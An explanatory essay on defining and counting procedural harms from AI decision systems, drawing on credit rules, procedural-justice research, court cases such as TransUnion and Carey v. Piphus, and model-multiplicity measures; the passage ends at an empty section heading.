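# Counting procedural harms from AI when no single outcome is visibly wrong

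## What a procedural harm is and why it is hard to see

A procedural harm is a setback to a person's interest in how a decision or service reaches them. An outcome harm is a bad result that somebody can point to in an individual case, such as an injury, a loss of money or a wrongful refusal. AI systems can cause both, but procedural harms are harder to count because they can happen when no result is visibly wrong.

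Suppose a lender uses an AI system to screen 100,000 loan applications and refuses 40,000. In 10,000 of the refusals, the letter gives a reason other than the one the system used. An applicant might read that her employment history is too short when the system had marked her down for existing debt. Nobody can show that any of the 40,000 refusals was wrong, and perhaps every one of those applicants would have defaulted. Still, 10,000 people were given a false reason for their refusal, and some will spend the next year trying to fix a problem that didn't cause it.

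US credit rules treat such a letter as a failure whether or not the refusal was justified. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary, requires the reasons a lender states to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name the factor but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that accurate reasons help to expose discrimination, let people correct a lender's mistakes, and show them how to improve their credit standing, which is useful even to someone the lender rightly refused. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a library entry from the National Consumer Law Center, records that in May 2025 the bureau withdrew its circular on refusals by complex algorithms. The accuracy requirement comes from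 the commentary, not from that circular.

### Process and result

The lender's refusals are results, while the letters, the data the lender collected, the criteria its system applied and any appeal it offers are parts of the process. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) illustrates the difference with an AI hiring system that recommends applicants from every group at matching rates but gives them no way to correct its results, so an audit of the rates would find no problem. Conversely, a transparent and easy-to-use process does not excuse results that keep going against one group.

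A process can go wrong even for people who get what they asked for. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different protected groups. Both get the loan. But the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. The decisions pass the usual tests of outcome fairness, even though the model applied different criteria to the two applicants.

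Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, argues that procedures matter for more than producing accurate results at a reasonable cost. Solum thinks a legal decision has legitimate authority over people only if they could take a meaningful part in the process behind it. The paper also considers the view that only accuracy and cost matter, since a fair procedure seems small comfort to someone who has suffered a substantive wrong. Whether an unfair process *harms* someone who would have got the same result anyway is a further dispute.

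### What a fair process contains

Most accounts of a fair process include notice, reasons, a hearing, consistent treatment and a way to correct errors. Notice means telling people that a decision has been made about them, how it was made, and on what grounds.

The psychological research behind this list began in the early 1970s, when John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran simulated legal disputes. Bobocel and Gosse describe this work in *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 handbook chapter. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control (the chance to present evidence) from outcome control (the power to settle the verdict). Participants preferred procedures that gave them process control and judged those procedures fairer, even when a third party had full control over the verdict. Later researchers renamed process control "voice" and called the extra satisfaction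 it brings the "fair process effect".

Gerald Leventhal, another social psychologist, came to the subject from the allocation of rewards. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure:

- **Consistency:** it works the same way for different people and at different times.
- **Bias suppression:** self-interest and narrow preconceptions do not drive the decision.
- **Accuracy:** the decision rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
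- **Correctability:** there are opportunities to modify or reverse a wrong decision.
- **Representativeness:** the procedure reflects the concerns of all the people and subgroups it may affect.
- **Ethicality:** it fits the moral values of the person judging it.

Leventhal was mostly speculating, though Bobocel and Gosse report that later studies have supported the rules. Tyler noted in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) that representation is the only criterion the two theories share. He then tested both sets of criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently shaped their judgements of fairness: whether the authorities were trying to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the opportunity for representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and bias. Consistency was not among them, although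 four earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion. One plausible reason is that a person who has had a single encounter with a police officer has little to compare it with, and users of AI systems have the same difficulty.

Neither theory lists notice or reasons separately. Solum describes notice and an opportunity to be heard as the most basic procedural rights in law. Candid reasons have a clearer place in later psychology. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) divides justice into distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational types, and puts candour and timeliness under the informational type. The invented lender's 10,000 letters lack candour.

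There is decent evidence that people want fair procedures for reasons beyond the fair outcomes they tend to produce. Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal all assumed that outcomes were the reason. MacCoun (2005) summarised three decades of research in which people cared about process even when the outcome was unfavourable, or when the process they wanted was slow or costly. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI hiring systems, which wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people value an appeal only because it can correct errors, they should value it more when errors are common. Offering an appeal raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and that effect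 did not grow with the error rate. Any change stayed within a five-point margin that the researchers had fixed in advance. The same held for an independent bias audit and for the option of asking for a human evaluation from the start.

This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the choices were hypothetical, every system on offer made some errors, and respondents were not told how often appeals succeed. Even so, the flat line is hard to explain if people value appeals only because they correct errors.

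A subtler problem is that this psychology mostly concerns *perceived* fairness. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, argued in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. That works well enough in a courtroom, where the parties can watch what happens, but badly for the lender, because a plausible false reason may well leave an applicant *more* satisfied than an awkward true one. Procedural harm therefore cannot simply mean dissatisfaction with a process.

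### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to meet that standard. Solum quotes his definitions at length.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that always meets it. In Rawls's example, the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, and so has every reason to cut equal shares. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The standard is clear, since the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, but no set of trial rules always meets it. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is, because the bets were fair.

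Lending resembles the trial in that there is a separate standard for a correct decision, roughly whether the applicant would have repaid. The added difficulty is that a refused applicant never gets the loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid. A reviewer with the lender's records can check how it treated each person, but usually not whether its decision was right. Other AI decisions are more like the bets. When a system picks one of forty equally good candidates for the last interview slot, there is no correct pick, so a reviewer can judge only the procedure.

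According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, most philosophers think a procedure's justice depends largely on the results it tends to produce. The entry adds that a procedure can also be unjust in itself, for instance by giving people too little opportunity to advance their claims or by making them reveal humiliating personal information.

### Three ways an AI system can fail people procedurally

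The failures that concern AI most directly are unequal access or service, unexplained steering, and a lost chance to contest.

Unequal service is the easiest procedural harm to picture. For example, a city's benefits chatbot might answer a question in English with the deadline and a full list of documents, but answer the same question in Spanish with a link to the home page. The Spanish speaker may still get the benefit, but with more work and worry. Explanations of automated decisions can also be unequal. Popoola and Sheppard cite research from 2020 that found these explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities.

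Steering means directing a person towards some options and away from others without telling them, or without telling them why. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guidance for the public sector, lists AI systems that "target, profile, or nudge" people without their knowledge among the potential harms. Steering is hard to spot because every list has to have some order. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes this problem at Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers. Participants in the research debated whether Kiva should order loans itself, for example by the time left to fund them, or let lenders sort and filter as they preferred. They also weighed showing each lender a diverse set of loans against showing a narrower set based on that lender's past activity.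 None of these designs is a procedural harm in itself. A design becomes steering when a lender mistakes a personalised selection for the whole range, or does not know why these loans came first. Borrowers whose loans appear lower down also have a stake in the order, and they are even less likely to know about it.

Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who can change it, with evidence that bears on it. The hiring system with matching group rates and no means of correction doesn't allow this at all. Partial failures are probably more common, because a working appeal needs several things. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts with the need for people to know that they can contest a decision and how to do it, which takes plain-language notice and easy filing. The reviewer also needs access to the information behind the decision, including information about the model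 when the reasons for an individual decision depend on it. The lender could run an excellent appeals desk and still deprive 10,000 people of a real appeal, because people given the wrong reason will bring the wrong evidence.

None of this implies that AI makes procedures worse overall. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that error and inconsistency are already widespread in government decisions on individual cases, and that AI could make first decisions more accurate, reasons easier to understand and appeals more accessible. It also warns that opacity and people's tendency to defer to automated output undermine procedural justice. A fair assessment compares the AI system with the human process it replaced, which may also have been bad.

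### Why the harm stays hidden

The people affected by a procedural harm are poorly placed to notice it. They often do not know that an AI system was involved. An applicant sees only her own letter, and the Spanish speaker does not see the English answer. Wang and colleagues note that automated screening often rejects job applications before any human reads them, and they cite surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for human-resources tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

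The losses are also small, uncertain, or both. An answer with too little detail wastes an hour of somebody's time. A false reason for a rejection lowers the odds that the next application succeeds, but no one can work out by how much for any particular person. Few people will hire a lawyer or write to a newspaper over losses like these.

The operator sees a system working as designed. The lender's reports cover approvals, defaults and processing times, all of which can look healthy. Even an operator who believes that a system wrongly excludes people may be unable to name one of them. In one survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, which Wang and colleagues also cite, 88% agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly.

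Standard fairness audits do not fill the gap. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, observe that formal metrics may fail to capture respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest. The reason is plain from the best-known metric, demographic parity, which requires that

P(approval | group A) = P(approval | group B).

That equation doesn't refer to the letter, so the lender could satisfy it exactly and still send all 10,000 false reasons. Catalogues of AI harms can have a similar gap. Leslie's list includes the denial of recourse and rights, but describes the damage as arising "in cases of injury or negative consequence", which ties the procedural failure to a bad result.

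### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event that somebody has recorded as an AI-related harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone caught it in time. Official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened, and is the denominator of a rate.

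For the lender's false reasons, the exposure is the 40,000 refusals, not the 100,000 applications, because approved applicants get no refusal letter. A false reason that a clerk spots before the letter goes out is a near miss. There could easily be no recorded incidents, since the people who received the letters have no particular cause to report them.

Whether an event is a near miss or a harm depends on what one counts as harm. Suppose an applicant receives a letter giving a false reason for a decision, isn't bothered by it, and never appeals or applies again. Someone who counts only outcome harms would call this a near miss at most, while someone who counts procedural harms would say the harm was complete when she read the letter.

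## When an unfair process harms someone whose result would have been the same

Suppose the lender was right to refuse the applicant who read a false reason and never appealed. She would not have gotten the loan even if the letter had been truthful. Most people would say the lender did something bad to her, but the usual definition of harm makes it hard to say what.

That definition comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who described harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". A person has an interest in something if she is better or worse off depending on how it goes. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that most articles on algorithmic harm don't define harm at all, and that those which do typically rely on Feinberg. They classify the account as counterfactual: an event harms a person if it leaves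 her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If W stands for how well off she is,

harm = W(without the fault) − W(with the fault),

whenever that difference is positive. If W covers only the result, and the fault left the result alone, the two terms are equal and the harm is zero.

The comparison has trouble even with ordinary bad results. Diberardino and colleagues mention the "pre-emption problem", which arises when one harm prevents a greater one. The comparison then registers no harm, because the person would not have been better off otherwise. A similar problem arises with AI systems, which often have several faults at once. Suppose a benefits system misreads a claimant's income and also loses her medical evidence, and either fault alone would lead it to refuse her. An auditor who tested the faults one at a time would find that fixing either one would not have got her the benefit,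 and would score both as harmless, although together they cost her the whole benefit.

One response to the puzzle is to concede that the refused applicant was not harmed but say that the lender wronged her. Another is to include the quality of the process in W, and a third is to include her chances in W.

### A wrong without a harm

Feinberg holds that to wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, through a "morally indefensible" act or omission. A person can be harmed without being wronged, for example by an earthquake or by a layoff that an automated system justifiably recommends. Diberardino and colleagues argue that writers on AI have conflated harms and wrongs, and so have missed wrongs that are not harms.

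Their example is a job seeker who applies to two companies. Company A's algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected group. She gladly accepts a job at Company B, and she disliked Company A so much that she would have turned down an offer from it anyway. They conclude that Company A wronged her but did not necessarily harm her.

A tally based on this view would count the times an operator breached a duty to someone. One advantage is that nobody would have to work out what would have happened without the breach. Calling these breaches wrongs also supports a stronger demand for action, since a person can suffer a harm without anyone owing her a remedy.

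But the tally would omit faults for which nobody is to blame. The city whose benefits chatbot gave worse answers in Spanish might have tested it with reasonable care. If so, "morally indefensible" seems too strong for the city's conduct, but the Spanish speaker still got worse service.

A more serious difficulty is that the class of wronged people has no clear boundary. Diberardino and colleagues discuss a hospital algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, and so was biased against Black patients when assigning extra care. They hold that the algorithm also wronged the white patients who benefited, because it treated them unjustly too, and that it may have wronged Black patients whose own care did not change. That may be right as moral philosophy, but it works poorly as a method of counting, because the total would include nearly everyone the algorithm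 scored and so reveal very little about how many patients the hospital had failed.

US courts can award nominal damages for an unfair process even when nobody has proved that it caused harm. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court considered two Chicago pupils whose schools had suspended them for 20 days without a proper hearing. A principal believed he had caught Jarius Piphus smoking marijuana. Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, had refused to take off an earring that his school regarded as a gang sign and he called a symbol of black pride. The appeals court had said that both boys should get substantial damages even if the schools had good grounds to suspend them. The Supreme Court ruled instead that if a proper hearing would have led to the same suspensions, and the boys could prove no other injury, they could recover only nominal damages of at most one dollar.

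The Court awarded the dollar because the right to a fair procedure does not depend on whether the person has a good case, and because it matters to society that officials respect that right. This is a decent model for a count, since it records one breach for each person. But it doesn't help rank the breaches, because a school that skips the hearing before a one-day suspension would owe the same dollar.

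### An interest in fair treatment itself

We may not need a separate category. If people have a stake in how others treat them, then an unfair process sets back an interest, and Feinberg's definition already covers it. The applicant with the false letter is worse off than she would have been with a true one, even though she would have been denied the loan either way. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers value appeals for more than error correction, which is some evidence that people have this stake.

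This view would count everyone who was treated worse than they should have been, including people who never find out. It would exclude faults that affect no particular person, such as a missing audit log for a system that never went live.

The pupils in *Carey* argued that due process guarantees a "feeling of just treatment", and that courts should therefore presume distress whenever an official denies due process. That feeling is different from the interest in being treated fairly. The US Supreme Court refused to presume distress, for good reasons. Some people aren't upset by procedural irregularities, and others don't know about them until they consult a lawyer. A suspended pupil's distress may also come from the suspension itself, in which case a hearing would not have spared him. The pupils could still claim for distress if they proved that the lack of a hearing had caused it.

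Unfair treatment can still be harmful when nobody notices it. An accountant who steals from a client harms her even if she never checks her balance.

The same question has arisen in European data protection law. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case against an Austrian company that had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. One man, offended that it had linked him with a particular party, claimed €1,000 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company had not passed the inference to anyone else, and the only harm he established was temporary feelings of upset, lost confidence and exposure.

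The Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also show damage and a causal link between the breach and the damage. National courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness, but the claimant must still show that it is damage, and the judgment gave little guidance on what counts. As Inforrm (2023) pointed out, the Court did not directly address whether losing control of one's personal data is damage in itself, although the GDPR's preamble gives it as an example. That question is very close to whether unfair treatment is a harm in itself.

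The main worry about this approach is that it makes harm too easy to invent. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge that a person can claim a stake in almost anything. They also note the reverse problem, that people used to bad treatment may not feel that anyone has set back their interests. The US Supreme Court majority raised a legal version of the worry in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit files, when it held, in words borrowed from an appeals judge, that Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence".

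The best reply ties the interest in a fair process to what people can do with one. A truthful letter, for instance, helps an applicant decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. This explains the interest without assuming that people value procedure for its own sake. But such interests often look like interests in getting better results later, which suggests that the applicant's real loss was a chance at a better result.

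### A lost chance, or an added risk

A loss of chance is a reduced probability of a good result, counted as a loss even when nobody can say what the result would have been. Suppose a claimant who knows the real reason for a refusal has a 12% chance of winning her appeal, and one who has a false reason has a 4% chance. Then

loss of chance = P(success | true reason) − P(success | false reason) = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

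Of the three approaches, only this one quantifies the harm. If the benefit is worth $5,000, the false reason cost her an expected $400.

But this approach does not solve the original puzzle. An applicant whom every honest reviewer would have refused had no chance to lose, so her loss is still zero. The approach also misses the harm when a website secretly steers a customer towards one of two equally good products. And the 12% is an estimate, which may be quite different depending on whether one compares the appellant with all appellants or only with those who have similar debts.

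A deeper doubt is whether a lost chance is a loss at all. Her appeal would have either succeeded or failed. If it would have succeeded, the false reason deprived her of the whole benefit, and otherwise it deprived her of nothing. On this view, the 8% describes our uncertainty about her appeal, not something that happened to her.

The outcome of *TransUnion* depended on a similar argument about risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold an add-on that flagged people whose first and last names matched a name on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The add-on checked nothing else, not even birth dates. After a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a flag, he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months at issue. The parties agreed that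 the flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files during that period.

The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the flags. The majority compared the other 6,332 to the subjects of a defamatory letter that its writer left in a desk drawer. They argued that they had at least faced a *risk* that TransUnion would send the flags out. The majority answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely.

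This argument is persuasive about the driver, because by the end of the journey everyone knows whether he hit her. It is much less persuasive about a false reason or a missing hearing. Nothing that happens later will reveal how the appeal would have gone, because the fault itself prevented the appeal. Anyone who waits to see whether the risk materialises will therefore never record a harm. If the reviewer could reasonably have decided either way, there may not even be a fact about how the appeal would have gone. People also value chances, and few would give away a lottery ticket before the draw just because it will probably lose.

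Even the *TransUnion* majority accepted that someone who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can seek a court order to prevent the harm. It objected to awarding damages for a risk that had not materialized.

The pupils in *Carey* had made the lost-chance argument decades earlier. They said that even if they had broken the rules, a hearing would have let them argue for leniency, and it "can never be known" what that might have achieved. The US Supreme Court replied in a footnote that the trial court could decide what would have happened, and would presumably consider how likely it was that mitigating circumstances would have swayed the school. If the judge uses the ordinary more-likely-than-not standard, a 30% chance of a shorter suspension is treated as no chance and a 60% chance as a certainty. That may be tolerable in one lawsuit, but it would badly distort a count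 of thousands of small chances.

### Who has to show that the result would have changed

Courts have to decide who loses when nobody can tell whether a fault changed the result. They rarely need to settle what harm is, and their decisions depend on the kind of fault and on what the person is asking for.

US criminal law treats some errors as "structural". A defendant who objects to one at trial and raises it on direct appeal is entitled to automatic reversal, without having to show that the verdict would have been different. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS delves into structural error* (2017) quotes an earlier description of such errors as ones whose effect "cannot be ascertained".

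The US Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* shows how easily a defendant can lose that advantage. During jury selection for Kentel Weaver's murder trial, the trial court closed the courtroom to the public for two days, excluding his mother and her minister. His lawyer did not object. Five years after his conviction, Weaver asked for a new trial, arguing that his lawyer had served him badly. The Supreme Court treated the closure as a structural error. But because Weaver raised it so late, and through a complaint about his lawyer, he had to show either a reasonable probability of a different outcome or a fundamentally unfair trial. He lost seven to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017).

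The Constitutional Law Reporter (2017) quotes Justice Kennedy's reasoning that a prompt objection lets the trial judge open the courtroom or explain the closure, whereas a late one brings a costlier and less certain retrial and unsettles a final verdict. Those are sensible reasons to be slow to reopen a murder conviction, but they don't apply well to counting procedural harms from AI. People often discover these faults late because the system hid them, and counting a fault doesn't reopen anybody's case.

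England applies a no-difference test more widely. Under the UK's *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, the High Court must refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the fault. Judges may grant a remedy anyway only for reasons of exceptional public interest. *Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) still described this as current law in June 2026. Parliament adopted the test even though English courts had long known the danger of guessing outcomes. In *John v Rees* (1969), the judge Robert Megarry warned that cases which look open and shut sometimes turn out not to be.

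The rule can excuse substantial faults. In *Bradbury*, a planning committee granted permission without considering assessments that the law required it to consider. The Court of Appeal's *Bradbury CA Judgment* recounts that the first judge found the breach but refused a remedy because the outcome would very probably have been the same.

More recently, the Court of Appeal has made it harder for public authorities to rely on guesswork. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) describes how Ms Hippolyte, a St Lucian national, applied to stay in Britain under a scheme for the Windrush generation of Commonwealth migrants and their families. The Home Secretary refused because Hippolyte's travel had broken her continuous residence, and never considered making an exception. The first judge held that this was unlawful but thought it highly likely that the application would have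 been refused anyway. In 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding that refusal was highly likely, because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done and the judge had in effect made the decision for her. The Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) concludes that an authority will normally need a witness statement to show that the outcome was highly likely to have been substantially the same.

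It seems right to put the same burden on the operator of an AI system, because the operator holds the records. Unlike a minister, an operator can often rerun the model with the fault corrected. But a rerun shows only what the model would have done, not what evidence a claimant would have sent if she had known the real reason for her refusal.

EU law treats some procedural faults more strictly than others. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, examine the invented case of Ms Tramp, whose local authority refuses her a licence for a newspaper kiosk because an AI program advised against it. The authority gives no real reasons and won't let her see the program. Under EU law, the lack of reasons is probably enough to annul the refusal, while the lack of access matters only if access would have changed the outcome. The difference makes sense because a person needs reasons to work out whether a decision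 is invalid and whether to challenge it. For the same reason, the authority can't save its decision by giving reasons after she has sued.

Missing reasons and structural errors both make it hard to find out whether they changed the result, so a rule that demanded proof that they did would reward the people who caused them. The same logic should apply to false reasons, and to AI systems that keep no record of how they reached a decision.

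A failed claim also doesn't prove that nothing bad happened. Piphus and Brisco had been denied due process, whatever damages they received. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed that under the GDPR, a person can complain to a regulator, and the regulator can fine a company, without anyone showing individual damage. A researcher who counted only successful claims for compensation would miss most of what these laws prohibit.

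### Does counting every defect make harm trivial?

*TransUnion* also involved a dispute about the letters the company sent. When Ramirez asked for his credit file, TransUnion sent it with a summary of his rights but left out the terrorist-list flag. A second letter told him about the possible match but did not repeat the summary. The other 8,184 people complained of the same defects. A jury awarded each person more than $7,300 across all the claims, for a total of over $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The US Supreme Court found that only Ramirez could claim damages for the letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them.

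The majority's reluctance is understandable. If every departure from the rules is a harm, a bank that sends a million letters in the wrong typeface has done more harm than a school district that denies a thousand pupils a hearing, and the word "harm" no longer helps anyone decide what to worry about.

The usual answer is to exclude defects that aren't material, but which cases remain depends heavily on the test used. The English test would exclude the typeface, but also the well-founded refusal with a false reason, which a count of procedural harms is supposed to include. A threshold of seriousness would be less strict, but the Court of Justice rejected one for GDPR claims partly because different courts would set it at different levels, as different auditors surely would too.

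A better filter is whether the defect affects what a reader can learn or do. The typeface doesn't, but a missing appeal deadline does because someone might need it to appeal, and so does a false reason because someone might act on it. An auditor can apply this test without guessing how any particular appeal would have ended.

By this test, TransUnion's letters were more than a formatting slip. The first listed people's rights without telling them about the flag, and the second told them about the flag without explaining their rights. Four justices would have let the whole class sue. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* summarises Justice Thomas's dissent as holding that TransUnion had breached duties it owed to each person, and that this was injury enough. That standard is too broad for counting harms, because it would include a wrong typeface whenever a statute prescribed one. The majority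 was right that an unopened letter confuses nobody. The letters therefore harmed somewhere between 1 and 8,185 people, and narrowing that range would take evidence about who read them.

A materiality test will not exclude every trivial case. A slightly vague sentence in a letter to a million people could pass the test a million times, so a count also needs some measure of how bad each case was.

### A working definition and a short test

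The most useful definition of procedural harm is based on a person's interest in being treated fairly. A case can be counted before anyone establishes whether the operator was to blame, which matters for liability, or how large any lost chance was, which matters for severity.

A procedural harm occurs when the process behind a decision or service fails to meet a standard that applies to it and, as a result, someone either loses a means of understanding, influencing or challenging what happened, or is treated worse than comparable people. It does not require proof that the result was wrong or would have changed.

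Four questions are enough to apply it:

1. **What standard applied?** It might come from a law, from the operator's own promises, or from the service that comparable users get.
2. **Did this person's case fall short of it?** Evidence about a whole group can support an estimate of how many people a fault affected, but it doesn't show which ones.
3. **What could the shortfall have kept the person from knowing, doing or receiving?** If the answer is nothing, the defect is immaterial.
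4. **Did the shortfall reach the person?** A false letter has to find a reader. Missing notice does its damage by never arriving.

Whoever does the counting should record the result separately, as changed, unchanged or unknown.

The refused applicant passes all four questions once she reads her false letter, and her result is recorded as unchanged. Both faults in the benefits claimant's case count, even though neither made a difference alone. The job seeker also counts, contrary to the view that Company A may have wronged her without harming her. She applied, and the company judged her by a criterion it should not have used. She would have turned the job down, but that shows only that she suffered no outcome harm. The white patients who gained from the hospital algorithm do not count, because it did not give them less information or worse treatment. TransUnion's 6,332 undisclosed flags were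 near misses, at least during the months the lawsuit covered.

Steering is the most awkward case because often no law or promise covers how a website should order a list. Whoever counts the harms then has to supply a standard, for example that a site should tell users when it has personalised their results. Readers who reject that standard have good reason to reject the count.

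## Measures computed from the model alone

A lender that refuses 40,000 applicants never learns which of them would have repaid. An auditor with a copy of the lender's model can still check how it treated them, for instance whether an equally accurate model would have approved a particular applicant, or whether that applicant could do anything to change the decision. Most of these checks use past cases with known outcomes to train models and compare their accuracy, but none requires knowing the right decision for that applicant.

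### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently. For example, two models can each be wrong about 10% of applicants but make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

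Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures. Both start from a baseline model h₀, the one the operator would deploy, and consider every rival h whose error rate is at most a small tolerance above the baseline's. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one rival would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that a switch to any single rival would change. For n people,

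ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the data on person i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree.

Suppose a baseline model and two equally accurate rivals judge ten people. Rival A disagrees with the baseline on persons 3 and 4, and rival B on persons 4 and 7. Three people could have had a different decision, so ambiguity is 3/10. Each rival changes at most two decisions, so discrepancy is 2/10. Because rival A is as accurate as the baseline, each must be right about one of persons 3 and 4, but the auditor can compute both measures without knowing which.

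To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues search, for each person, for the most accurate model that would reverse the decision about them. If that model's error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts toward ambiguity. They applied this method to simple linear models on eight US datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. One dataset came from records of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity on the COMPAS dataset was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

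These numbers are so high partly because reoffending is hard to predict. The best linear model on the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the time. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, which gives the bound

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error rate) + tolerance.

A baseline that erred on only 5% of cases could have a discrepancy of at most 11% at the same tolerance.

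The results also depend on how thoroughly one searches for rival models. When Marx and colleagues tried a quick search, fitting 1,100 models that differed only in two technical settings, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. In the experiments in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million, provided the small set varied both the training data and the model settings. This is consistent with the low figure from Marx and colleagues' quick search, which did not vary the data. Any reported ambiguity is best read as a minimum, and it means little unless the tolerance is also reported. To compare error rates, Marx and colleagues used the training data, whereas *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses separate test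 data, which is safer for complex models that can memorise their training cases.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. In COMPAS data on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures to risk scores, reports 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people in predictions of rearrest. Because the gap between Black and white defendants reverses between the two studies, each gap should be reported with the outcome predicted and the definition of ambiguity used.

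Models can also produce the same refusal for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity, and tests for it by comparing the features that seem to matter most in pairs of models that reach the same decision. Differences in these features suggest, but don't prove, that the models work differently inside. For the lender, this could mean that one model refuses an applicant because of her debts and an equally accurate one refuses her because of her short employment history. A refusal letter could accurately state either model's reason. But if she pays off her debts and the lender has meanwhile switched models, she may be refused again for a reason not given in the first letter.

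### How often retrained models agree

Ambiguity counts a person in the same way whether one obscure rival would reverse her decision or half of them would. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a measure that separates these cases. They draw many random samples from the training data, train a model on each sample, and check how often two of those models agree about the same person. If B models split into B₀ refusals and B₁ approvals,

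self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all give the same decision, about 0.70 if 18 differ from the other 83, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50, which makes the decision effectively a coin toss.

The formula does not use correct answers, which is useful when past decisions were biased. However, it gives a perfect score to a person about whom every model is wrong.

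On the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Yet the models' average error rates differed little between racial groups, so an ordinary fairness audit would have found little. On an income dataset, most people scored above 0.9, but decisions about men were less stable than those about women.

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues also tried making no automated decision about anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. On the income data, the error rate among the people this rule set aside was close to 40%, compared with 17% for an ordinary model, so unstable decisions were also much more likely to be wrong. But on the COMPAS data, the simplest version of the rule would set aside almost half of all cases, and somebody would have to decide those another way.

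*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends self-consistency from retrained copies to whole Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well. Listing every model in such a set is usually impossible, so the paper derives a lower bound on average self-consistency, which an auditor can use to state the worst-case arbitrariness.

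### Refusals that nothing can change

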